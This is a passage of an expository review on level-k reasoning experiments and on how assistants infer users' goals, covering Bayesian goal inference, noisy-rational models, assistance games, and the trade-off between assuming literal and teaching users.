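Both groups asked for less when the bonus was larger. In most conditions, the most common requests moved from 19 and 18 (levels 1 and 2) to 18 and 17 (levels 2 and 3), as the theory predicts.

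But a larger bonus can lower requests without making anyone think harder. Suppose a student expects 40% of opponents to ask for 20, 50% to ask for 19 and 10% to ask for 18. With a bonus of 20, her best request is 19, which earns 32 tokens on average, against 29 for asking for 18. With a bonus of 80, her best request is 18, which earns 59 on average, against 56 for asking for 19. Her reasoning and her expectations of others are the same in both cases, but the token she gives up by asking for less matters less when the bonus is larger.

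The results on opponents are harder to explain that way, because the payoffs stayed the same. Science and high-scoring students asked for slightly more against the other group, which means they acted at a lower level, but the difference is only weakly significant. It was clearer when they played against a number that someone from the other group had chosen for a game within that group. Their average request then rose to 18.0, which suggests that they were also thinking about whom their opponent had been trying to outwit.

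With the larger bonus, these students no longer acted at a significantly lower level against the other group. Alaoui and Penta suggest that the students expected anyone to reason well with enough money at stake.

The humanities and low-scoring students played much the same way against both groups. This fits the theory if they were already reasoning as far as they could. Oddly, their requests were lower throughout, which would mean they reasoned more deeply. Arad and Rubinstein found that many of the lowest requests in the original game were guesses, and the same may be true here.

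Another way to test the theory is to make reasoning harder by giving people something else to think about. In *Essays on Strategic Sophistication*, Zhao (2021) had 111 people memorise either three or seven letters while they played two-person guessing games. They earned nothing from a game if they got the letters wrong. They also knew how many letters their opponent had to remember.

When the opponent had seven letters, having seven letters instead of three lowered a player's level in 40% of comparisons and raised it in 11%. But when the opponent had only three, the same increase lowered the player's level in 21% and raised it in 36%. Zhao suggests that people may have tried harder when they saw that their opponent had the easier task. Differences between the games may also explain the result, because the games in each comparison had different ranges and targets, and Georganas and colleagues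 had already found that people's levels change from one guessing game to the next.

The results for the opponent's memory task are mixed too. When their opponent's task got harder, people with seven letters to remember raised their level more often than they lowered it, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. People who did well on a short intelligence test followed the predictions more closely.

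Zhao also had people play against a computer that always chose the equilibrium guess, which gave them a reason to think as far as they could. With three letters to remember, they played at a lower level against people than against the computer in 48% of comparisons, and at a higher level in 18%. The changing games are a problem here too, but the result agrees with Jin's finding that many people who act at level 2 can reason further.

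### Practice

These experiments mostly withheld results until the end so that people couldn't learn from them, but users of an assistant see its response every time. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, studied how depth changes with practice in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets 25 points. If only one defects, that player gets 50 and the other gets 12. If both cooperate, each gets 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version. Each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another.

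In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so everyone at level 1 or above would defect and their choices wouldn't show which level they were. Gill and Rosokha therefore applied the levels to whole strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. A level-0 player picks one of ten strategies at random, and the higher levels build on that as usual.

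The 394 students played 25 of these games, with random rematching between games. In the first and last games, they also reported how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy. The researchers needed these estimates because students at different levels can choose the same strategy. For example, when mutual cooperation pays only 32, always defecting is best both for someone who expects others to choose strategies at random and for someone who expects everyone to defect.

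In the first game, 14.7% of students fitted only level 1 and 20.1% fitted only level 2, allowing for small errors. By the last game, 7.6% fitted only level 1 and 32.7% fitted only level 2. In both games, most students fitted either both levels or neither.

People seem to reason further with practice. But by the last game, a student had seen the results of 24 earlier games, so one who expected others to play like level-1 players may have worked this out or may just have remembered what people usually did.

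Cognitive ability also made a difference. Among students who fitted only one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of visual patterns were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Cooper and colleagues also found that people with higher scores on a similar test used higher levels more often. But Georganas and colleagues found that their quizzes, which included an intelligence test and a memory test, mostly failed to predict students' levels. How clever Ana's messages sound would therefore give an assistant little evidence of her depth.

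Deeper reasoning didn't make the students in the Prisoner's Dilemma less cooperative, either. Under a classification that assigns more students to a level, 84% of level-2 students chose to always defect in the first game when mutual cooperation paid 32. When it paid 48, none chose a strategy that starts by defecting, and 36% chose to always cooperate. They expected others to be willing to cooperate, so it made sense to cooperate too.

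### When the other player is an AI

If people adjust their depth to how able an opponent seems, their beliefs about AI should affect how they play against it. Barak and Costa-Gomes found that 72 students guessed an average of 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Half guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18.2, while 38% guessed higher, by an average of 7.3.

Much of the drop in the average comes from the additional guesses of 0. Without the zeros, the averages were 30.5 against people and 27.2 against the models. Students who had solved a two-player version, where 0 can never lose, were somewhat more likely to choose 0 against the models. Alaoui and Penta's account would predict this, since these students had spare reasoning capacity and could use it against an opponent they thought was capable.

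Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six mentioned the models' reasoning. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number, so that everyone would share the £3 prize, and one expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. These five based their guesses on the goals they expected the models to have rather than on how deeply the models would reason, and a measure of depth can't capture that difference.

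The size of the shift is also uncertain, because everyone played against people first. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several other versions before the relevant guess against people, so they had less left to learn. In those sessions the averages differed by only 4.1, which wasn't statistically significant, though the share of zeros still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%. People also don't always adjust to AI opponents. In a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, they hardly changed their play.

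The students who guessed 0 because they overestimated the models still beat the models' guesses of 50. Overestimating an assistant can do more harm. Suppose Ana writes "the usual, but my sister is staying", expecting the assistant to remember that her sister can't stand decaf. If it doesn't make the connection, it orders decaf. The more Ana thinks the assistant can work out, the more she leaves unsaid, and the more goes wrong if she is mistaken.

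Someone who underestimates the assistant may instead spell out every detail to be safe, and an assistant that assumes people mention only what matters will read too much into some of them. In both cases, the assistant needs to know what the user expects it to understand. Those expectations may come from an older model or another company's product, and they can change after one surprising reply.

### From strangers to a regular helper

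The levels people reach in one-off games are probably the least useful part of these findings for an assistant, because they vary too much between games, even for the same person. The reasons they vary are more likely to apply outside the games. Ana probably thinks less about how the assistant will read her message when she orders coffee between meetings than when she sits down to ask about a contract. An assistant could allow for such changes by updating its estimate of her level as they talk.

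But everyday help may not need much of this reasoning. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) argues that people mostly follow familiar scripts and think about other minds only when a script runs into trouble. In the paper's example, you are working in a hot office when a colleague asks you to open the window. You get up automatically, and you don't wonder why they asked until you have to squeeze past them because they are sitting closer to the window than you are.

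van der Meulen and colleagues also cite work on cooperative counting tasks, where partners who already have a shared strategy can find good solutions without continuing to think about each other. They did have to think about each other to arrive at the strategy, and it works only until the rules or the partner change.

This suggests that practice can have a different effect when people want the same thing. The students in the Prisoner's Dilemma appeared to reason further as they gained experience, but someone can gradually stop reasoning about a reliable helper. The first time Ana leaves out "decaf", she considers whether the assistant will understand, and by the thirtieth time she does it out of habit. Her message still means "same as last time", so the assistant can get her order right without knowing how much thought she put into the message.

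The habit becomes a problem when the assistant changes. A new version that interprets short messages differently is effectively a new partner for Ana, but it has the same name and appears in the same window, so she has no reason to start thinking about how it reads her messages until the wrong coffee arrives.

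## How an assistant works back from behaviour to goals

To order the right coffee for Ana, an assistant has to work backwards from what she did to what she wants. People do this with each other all the time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. Perhaps she changed her mind about her destination, or has just posted a letter and is rushing to her next errand. To choose between such explanations, we can ask what someone with each goal would have done.

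Goal inference turns that question into arithmetic. Suppose a kitchen assistant is helping a cook who wants to make either a frittata or a soufflé. It begins with a prior, which is how likely each goal is before the cook does anything. Say that's 75% for the frittata and 25% for the soufflé, because she makes frittatas more often. It also needs a model of how she would act with each goal. Say she separates the yolks from the whites 95% of the time when making a soufflé and 5% of the time when making a frittata. The assistant then sees her separate the eggs and applies Bayes' rule:

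P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

For the soufflé, the top of the fraction is 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.2375. For the frittata, it is 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. P(action) is the sum of the two, 0.275, so the probability of a soufflé rises from 25% to 0.2375 / 0.275, or about 86%. If the cook had fetched only two eggs, the assistant would have learned nothing about which dish it was, because both need eggs.

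Any assumption about how deeply a person reasons goes into P(action | goal), the probability that they would take an action given their goal. A cook who wants the assistant to heat the oven might separate the eggs early, where it can see her, but a cook who has forgotten about the assistant won't. The assistant can therefore draw different conclusions from the same action, even if the possible goals, the prior and Bayes' rule are the same for both cooks.

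People's judgments fit this account well, at least in simple settings. Baker and colleagues showed people animated figures moving through mazes, and a model of this kind predicted quite accurately which goals people thought the figures had. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Jern and colleagues in which people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each showed that the chooser liked a particular item. For example, taking one sweet when you could have had two others is good evidence that you like it, but taking one electric shock instead of two others isn't. For sweets, people's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes rational choice.

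But as Liu and colleagues point out, people's actual choices are much less rational than that. An assistant could therefore interpret behaviour exactly as a human observer would and still be wrong about the person.

### How much one choice proves

The usual way to fill in P(action | goal) is the noisy-rational model. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, trace it to a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. The probability that a person with goal g chooses option c is

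P(c | g) = e^(β × value of c under g) / [sum of e^(β × value of each option under g)]

where β (beta) is the noise parameter. Despite its name, a higher β means less noise.

β also determines how much an assistant should conclude from a single choice. Suppose there are two equally likely goals and two options, and each option is worth one unit more than the other under one of the goals. After seeing one choice, the assistant should be 73% sure of the matching goal if β is 1 and 99.3% sure if it is 5. If the person's finger slipped, that is how sure the assistant will be of the wrong goal.

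Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recommend choosing a low β when its true value is uncertain. If β is too low and people make no mistakes, their choices still point to the right goal, only less strongly. If β is too high, the assistant treats people's mistakes as evidence of what they want. The best kind of feedback to ask for also depends on β. In simulations, watching a person do a task was more informative than asking them to compare two options when the person made few errors, but less informative when they made many.

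Developers also use this model to train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that developers usually keep β fixed, and proposes adjusting it for each comparison according to how reliable the person's judgment is likely to be.

The formula also depends on which options the person had. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the example of someone switching off a robot. The person could have done nothing, so the robot should conclude that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping. But if the person knocked the switch with an elbow, they weren't choosing between options, and the robot learns to avoid something harmless.

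### Two players and one payoff

So far, this section has described a person who acts as if alone while the assistant watches. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that this leaves out much of what people do when they want help. Someone who wanted a robot to learn to make coffee, for example, would slow down and show it where the spare beans are, rather than make a cup as quickly as possible.

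They describe the problem as a game between a human and a robot, now generally known as an assistance game. The game has a set of possible situations, a set of actions for each player and a rule for how those actions change the situation. The payoff depends on what both players do and on a goal, θ (theta), which is drawn at random at the start. Both players know how likely each goal was, but only the human sees which one was drawn. From then on, the players see each other's actions and receive the same payoff.

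The robot's aim is always to get the human what she wants, so learning that she wants coffee doesn't make the robot want coffee for itself. Because they share a payoff, both do better if the robot understands her goal. This gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without adding either as a separate objective.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

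Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only about her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects her to think this way concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 on her own turn, she gains 4.1 on the robot's.

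More generally, making two staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each item leads to 51. One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By the same reasoning, it is better than two of the other item when θ is below about 0.554. Someone who thinks only about her own turn makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The robot now has a reason to expect the human to teach it, because it would be wrong to conclude "exactly 0.5" from a paperclip and a staple. The mistake is harmless here, since making 50 of each is the best response anyway. But the human no longer behaves as the robot assumes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers to expect this from experienced users.

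They also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid with several good areas. A person who only wanted to score points went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. A person who wanted to teach visited more of them, and the robot did better afterwards. The robot did best when it expected moderate noise in the person's behaviour. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and it couldn't tell many goals apart if it expected perfection, because they led to the same best route. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also found teaching behaviour in the solutions to larger assistance games.

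All of those teachers were simulated, but real people also change what they do when teaching. In two experiments, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, found systematic differences between people doing a task and people showing someone else how to do it. When the task was to cross a grid of coloured tiles, the people teaching were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles more than once.

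### The ladder

We can order users and assistants by what each assumes about the other. The lowest level is a literal user like Ben. The next is an assistant that assumes all users are literal, followed by a user who chooses her actions to teach that assistant, and then an assistant that assumes users are teaching it.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) both use this ladder but number its rungs differently.

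| | Responds to | Milli and Dragan | Lazarski and Fisac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal user | Only the task | Human 0 | Human 0 |
| Assistant that assumes a literal user | Literal user | Robot 0 | Robot 1 |
| Teaching user | Assistant that assumes a literal user | Human 1 | Human 2 |
| Assistant that assumes a teaching user | Teaching user | Robot 1 | Robot 3 |

This is the same construction as in the level-k model, and *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, explicitly bases its version on the cognitive hierarchy. Lazarski and Fisac count each step of reasoning as a level, so their teaching user is at level 2, well within the range that people reach in experiments. Milli and Dragan count a user and the assistant that anticipates her behaviour as one level, so they place the same teaching user at level 1.

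A level-0 player in the guessing game picks a number at random or names a favourite, but a literal user has a goal and may plan many steps ahead to reach it. She is at the bottom of the ladder only because she doesn't reason about the assistant.

The ladder couldn't start with a random user, because random actions reveal nothing about a person's goal. An assistant that expected random actions would ignore everything the user did, so she would have no reason to try to teach it. It therefore matters a great deal whether "level 0" means a user who acts at random or one who simply gets on with her task.

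### Is the grass allowed?

Milli and Dragan illustrate the ladder with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person take the pavement when the grass would have got her to her destination equally well.

Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that grass is allowed and that it isn't. If grass isn't allowed, any sensible person takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal user has no reason to prefer either route, so she takes the pavement half the time. For a robot that assumes a literal user, the probability that grass is allowed is therefore

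(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + 1 × ½) = ⅓

A teaching user notices that walking on the pavement would leave this robot unsure. If grass is allowed she can remove all doubt by walking on it, so she always does. A robot that assumes a teaching user therefore takes the pavement as proof that grass isn't allowed:

(0 × ½) / (0 × ½ + 1 × ½) = 0

Each robot is right about its own kind of user. The table shows what happens when they meet the other kind.

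| Person who takes the pavement | Correct probability that grass is allowed | Robot that assumes a literal user | Robot that assumes a teaching user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal user | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
| Teaching user | 0 | ⅓ | 0 |

The robot that expects teaching infers too much from a literal user. She may have taken the pavement for no particular reason, but the robot treats her choice as proof that grass is forbidden and takes the long way round every lawn. An assistant makes the same mistake when it sends Ben decaf because he left out a word.

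Ordinary evidence can't correct this certainty. If she walks across the grass the next day, the robot has ruled out the only goal that would explain it, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Allowing for noise helps. Suppose the robot expects a user who is teaching it to walk on allowed grass only 95% of the time, and expects people to stray onto forbidden grass 1% of the time. After seeing her on the pavement, it lowers its probability for allowed grass to about 5%, and seeing her on the grass the next day raises that to 83%.

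The robot that assumes a literal user infers too little from a user who is teaching. She took the pavement to show that grass is forbidden, but the robot still assigns a probability of one in three to grass being allowed. Whether this error matters depends on the stakes. If crossing allowed grass earns three points and crossing forbidden grass loses one point, the robot's expected gain from crossing is a third of a point, so it walks over the lawn she was trying to protect.

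More evidence does help this robot. If it sees her choose the pavement on a second occasion, the probability falls from a third to a fifth, and after five occasions it is 1 in 33. (This assumes that a literal user chooses afresh each time. Someone who always takes the pavement out of habit would lead the robot to the wrong answer just as steadily.)

Milli and Dragan go on to compare the two mistakes and argue that expecting too much teaching is the worse one.

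### Getting through to the assistant

One good reason to still build assistants that expect teaching is that a literal interpretation can leave the user with no way to correct the assistant. Lazarski and Fisac show this with a person and a robot building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The person wants either an L, which needs one block on top and one at the side, or a wider shape, which needs both at the side.

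Suppose she wants the wider shape, but the robot gives that only a 20% chance. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted an L would do the same half the time, so a robot that assumes a literal user raises the probability of the wider shape only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. It puts its own block on top and completes an L. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have ruled out the wider shape, so she would have got an L either way.

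Assuming that she never makes mistakes doesn't help, because a perfectly rational person who wanted an L could still have started at the side. If the robot's prior for the wider shape is b, seeing one move can raise that probability to at most 2b / (1 + b), a limit Lazarski and Fisac call an inference ceiling. The ceiling is below one half whenever b is below one third. The same ceiling applies in the pavement example, where a robot with even priors can be at most two thirds sure that grass is forbidden.

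A robot that expects the person to be teaching it avoids this problem. It reasons that if she had wanted an L, she would have made that clear by starting on top, which would have taken no extra effort. It therefore concludes from a block at the side that she wants the wider shape, whatever it believed before.

But the user's reason for teaching is fragile. If she knew exactly how the literal robot would respond, either move would get her one correct block and one wrong one, and she would have no preference. She prefers the side only because that move leaves the robot less certain, and so slightly more likely to put its block in the right place by mistake. Lazarski and Fisac's proof assumes a user rational enough to act on that advantage, however small, but real people would probably need a more obvious reason.

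Fisac and colleagues tested a similar idea in a simulated kitchen. A person wants soup, but the robot has inferred that she is making salad. At one point she pauses instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes a literal user misses what this means. A robot that expects her to teach it infers from the same pause that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, and helps her make soup.

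In simulations with four possible recipes and β at 5, the pair made the right dish 97% of the time when the person taught and the robot expected her to. They made it 46% of the time when she ignored the robot's inferences and the robot assumed she would. With very noisy behaviour (β at 1), the figures fell to 29% and 24%. The simulations show how much a pair can gain by moving up the ladder together, but they don't include a robot that expects teaching from a person who isn't teaching.

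Calculating how many levels of reasoning to model is not easy either. The user can reason about what the robot expects, the robot can reason about that, and so on without end. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by looking for a pair of strategies that already fit each other. In Lazarski and Fisac's block task, reasoning one level at a time reaches such a pair at the fourth level. General assistance games are much harder. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods for players who interact repeatedly, but these guarantee only about 63% of what the best joint plan would achieve. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. The 63% guarantee also requires the human to follow an algorithm.

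*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same framework to a conversational assistant that decides when to ask questions, with the user's possible goals written in ordinary language. To make the test more realistic, the assistant's model of the user differs from the simulated user it is tested on.

Even a user and an assistant who both expect teaching can misunderstand each other. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red button and a blue button who wants a robot to fetch either a red object or a blue one. Pressing the red button for the red object is the obvious convention, but pressing it for the blue object works just as well if the person and the robot both expect it. Most people would settle on the obvious convention without discussing it. Someone who doesn't know that the robot is watching might press whichever button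 is closer.

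## When an assistant expects more teaching than people do

A robot that expects teaching would treat that careless press as a signal. Milli and Dragan asked whether this mistake is worse than the opposite one, where a person is teaching and the robot doesn't realise it. The answer might seem to depend on the task, but they proved that it doesn't. In any common-payoff game, a literal assistant with a teaching user does at least as well as an assistant that expects teaching with a literal user. (A "literal assistant" is one that assumes its user is literal.)

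### A three-line proof

The user and the assistant receive the same payoff. Let U(H, R) be its average when the user behaves in way H and the assistant behaves in way R. The proof uses two definitions.

The first is the assistant's best response to a user, BR(H). For every possible R,

U(H, BR(H)) ≥ U(H, R)

The user only has to make an improving response, which means doing at least as well as before against the same assistant. If H_k is her old behaviour and R_k is the assistant's best response to it, then her new behaviour, IR(R_k), satisfies

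U(IR(R_k), R_k) ≥ U(H_k, R_k)

This requires much less of people than a best response would. They can teach clumsily, as long as teaching doesn't leave the pair worse off.

Now start with a literal user, H0. The literal assistant R0 is the best response to H0, the teaching user H1 is an improving response to R0, and the assistant that expects teaching, R1, is the best response to H1. The four possible pairs then have a fixed order:

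U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

Each inequality takes one line to prove:

1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to H1.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 is an improving response to R0.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to H0.

The pair in which the assistant underestimates the user's teaching ranks second, and the pair in which it overestimates the teaching ranks last, so underestimating is safer. But the best pair is a user who teaches and an assistant that expects teaching, so an assistant that knew its user was teaching in this way would have no reason to take her literally.

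The ranking also doesn't show how large the gaps are, and any of them can be zero. In the paperclip and staple game, for example, the wrong assumption doesn't reduce performance.

The proof works for any two neighbouring levels of the ladder, but not for levels further apart. Ana leaves out "decaf" because she expects the assistant to already be expecting teaching and to fill the gap, which puts her a level above H1. A literal assistant could get her order wrong every time she uses this shorthand, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that misreading Ana is any better than misreading Ben.

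### How many users have to be teaching

An assistant usually doesn't know which kind of user it has. Suppose a share p of users are teaching and the rest are literal. Expecting teaching brings a gain with the first group and a cost with the second:

G = U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0)

C = U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1)

The first and third lines of the proof guarantee that neither is negative. Expecting teaching pays if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that

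p > C / (G + C)

If the gain and the loss are equal, more than half of users have to be teaching. If the loss is nine times the gain, more than 90% have to be.

We can calculate both numbers for Lazarski and Fisac's block-building task, where the person wants an L 80% of the time and a wider shape 20% of the time. Each correctly placed block adds one point and each misplaced block subtracts one, so two correct blocks score 2, and one correct block and one misplaced block score 0.

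The literal assistant always ends up with an L. It earns 2 when the user wants an L and 0 when she doesn't, an average of 1.6 whether or not she teaches. The assistant that expects teaching always builds the right shape for a user who teaches. But a literal user who wants an L puts her block at the side half the time, and this assistant then wrongly concludes that she wants the wider shape. Its average with literal users is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

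| | Literal assistant | Assistant that expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching user | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Literal user | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The gain and the cost are both 0.4, so expecting teaching pays if more than half of users teach. The break-even share depends heavily on how common the wider shape is. If a share b of people want it, and b is below one third, the break-even share is (1 − 3b) / (1 − b). That is 14% when b is 30%, but 78% when b is 10% and 89% when b is 5%. A subtle sign that someone wants something unusual is more likely to be an accident, so the assistant needs more reason to think that users send such signs on purpose. (When b is above one third, both assistants respond in the same way and the choice doesn't matter.)

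These averages don't show which users get the wrong shape. The literal assistant gives the wrong shape to everyone who wants the wider one, and they can't prevent it. The other assistant gives the wrong shape to half of the literal users who want an L, but those users could avoid this by starting on top.

Lazarski and Fisac make a similar point in reply to Milli and Dragan, arguing that an assistant that expects teaching gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is wrong, because it responds more to what they do. This argument is good when people can see what went wrong and try again, but weaker for someone like Ben, who would first have to discover that the assistant had inferred something from a word he left out.

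### The test on human data

Milli and Dragan tested their result on data from the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues. Sixty people recruited online moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, giving eight possible sets of rules. Participants knew the rules and earned two cents per point.

In the literal condition, people earned points only for their own moves. In the teaching condition, they also knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points too. The people who were teaching looped back over tiles more often (1.38 times on average, against 0.10) but won about as many points on their own grids.

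The two simulated robots watched these moves and guessed which of the eight sets of rules applied. Both started by treating all eight as equally likely. The literal robot used a noisy-rational model of someone who only wants points. The other robot expected the person also to value any move that made a literal observer more confident in the right answer. Milli and Dragan used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to match people's behaviour best, so the test was fair to the teaching model.

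As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the other robot with people who were teaching, which the theorem doesn't predict, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. If the difference is real, expecting teaching wouldn't improve overall performance however many users taught, because it wouldn't help even with them.

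This is consistent with the proof, whose first line requires the robot to respond as well as possible to the people it actually meets. This robot responded to a model of them instead. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the robot that expected teaching did better.

One explanation is that some people weren't teaching even though they had been asked to. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people in the literal condition. Milli and Dragan therefore simulated a group in which 70% followed the teaching model and the rest the literal one. The accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

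They also tried a model in which each person switches between the two ways of acting from one move to the next. For the group as a whole, the best fit had people following the teaching model on half of their moves. Mixing in even 1% of the other model fitted much better than using either model alone, perhaps because each model gives almost no probability to a few of the moves people made. With everyone simulated at 50%, the robot that expected teaching was right 97% of the time. When each simulated person had the mixture that best fitted a real one, its accuracy fell back to 90%, so differences between people reduced accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did.

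But a robot that is right 90% of the time would still have beaten the literal robot, so these mixtures explain only part of the result. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot handles these departures better. That seems a fair reading of the data, but the data come from one experiment with one kind of task.

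The experiment was also unusually favourable to teaching. Participants were told that another person was watching to learn from them, and they were paid for that learner's success. Users of an assistant seldom get such clear encouragement to teach. In the literal condition, the teaching model was the better fit for only about 10% of people, and some of those may just have been wandering. In the block-building task, 10% would be too few even if 30% of people wanted the wider shape.

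### Better predictions and worse guesses

Giving the robot the mixed model, which fits people better, did not help when Milli and Dragan tried it. They point out that a model can be better at predicting what people do and still be worse at inferring what they want.

Their proof is a small made-up example, which we can retell with coffee. Nine customers each want either decaf or ordinary coffee. Three want decaf, of whom two ask for "decaf" and one just for "coffee". Six want ordinary coffee, of whom four ask for "ordinary" and two for "coffee". Two models give the probability of each request. The first matches the customers exactly:

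| First model | "Decaf" | "Coffee" | "Ordinary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants decaf | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Wants ordinary | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The second is wrong about the people who want ordinary coffee:

| Second model | "Decaf" | "Coffee" | "Ordinary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants decaf | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Wants ordinary | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A model's score is the product of the probabilities it gives to the nine requests that customers made. The first model scores (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, which is four times the second model's score of (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵.

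Now suppose an assistant uses each model to work out what the customers want, starting from even odds. Both models are certain about anyone who says "decaf" or "ordinary", so only the three customers who say "coffee" matter. The first model gives each of them a 1/2 chance of wanting either kind. The probability it gives to the three correct answers together is therefore (1/2)³, or 0.125. The second model gives ordinary coffee a 2/3 chance, which is right for two of the three, so it scores (1/3) × (2/3)², or 0.148. (The paper has an extra factor of 2/3 in this last product, which would reverse the result, but the correct figure follows from its tables.)

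The first model loses because the assistant starts from even odds, although twice as many of these customers want ordinary coffee. The second model's mistake happens to offset this error. With the true odds of two to one, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128. Correcting one of an assistant's assumptions can therefore make its conclusions worse if another is still wrong.

A model can also improve its predictive score by getting irrelevant details right. A model that correctly predicted which customers say "please" would predict messages better but would be no better at choosing the coffee. Milli and Dragan suggest that the gap between prediction and inference may help explain why the robot that expected teaching did poorly, even though its model predicted the teaching group's moves better than the literal model did.

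### When the model is slightly wrong

Small errors in an assistant's model of people can lead to large errors about their goals, which makes the choice of starting model more important. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, like pressure on a joystick, it is always possible to construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the assistant expects but whose goals it gets badly wrong. This person departs from the assistant's expectations only at the precise actions it happens to observe, which real people are unlikely to do.

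Their more hopeful result assumes that behaviour changes with a person's goals in a regular way. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. Under a precise version of this condition, called strong log-concavity,

average squared error about the goal ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error about the goal. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

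To test this with human behaviour, the researchers had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and used it in place of a real player. They then gave the assistant a series of models of the player, ranging from near-perfect play to an exact match with the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the assistant inferred where the player was trying to land.

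This result and Milli and Dragan's can both be true, though they look like opposites. In Lunar Lander, the assistant's model moved steadily towards the exact truth. The mixed model of people who teach was only a better approximation, and its remaining errors could still have been where accuracy mattered for inferring the rules.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly which errors the noisy-rational model can tolerate. With unlimited data, the model leads to the right conclusion about what is best for a person as long as her most likely action in each situation is the best one. This holds however often she slips, and even if the assistant has the wrong value for the noise. A model that assumes perfect choices can't tolerate any error.

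A literal but clumsy user can easily meet that condition, but a user who is teaching may not. The person who slightly prefers staples makes one of each item on purpose, so an assistant that treats her choice as noise will get her preference wrong, no matter how many such choices it sees. A literal assistant is safer in Milli and Dragan's ranking, but it can still be wrong about people who teach.

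Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They prove that if behaviour changes smoothly with preferences, as it does in the noisy-rational model, even a tiny error about behaviour can lead an assistant to infer nearly the opposite preferences. A tiny error about how much the person cares about the future can also make the inferred preferences seriously wrong. They criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring errors in a way that can rate opposite goals as close together, and for leaving it unclear how often the log-concavity condition holds.

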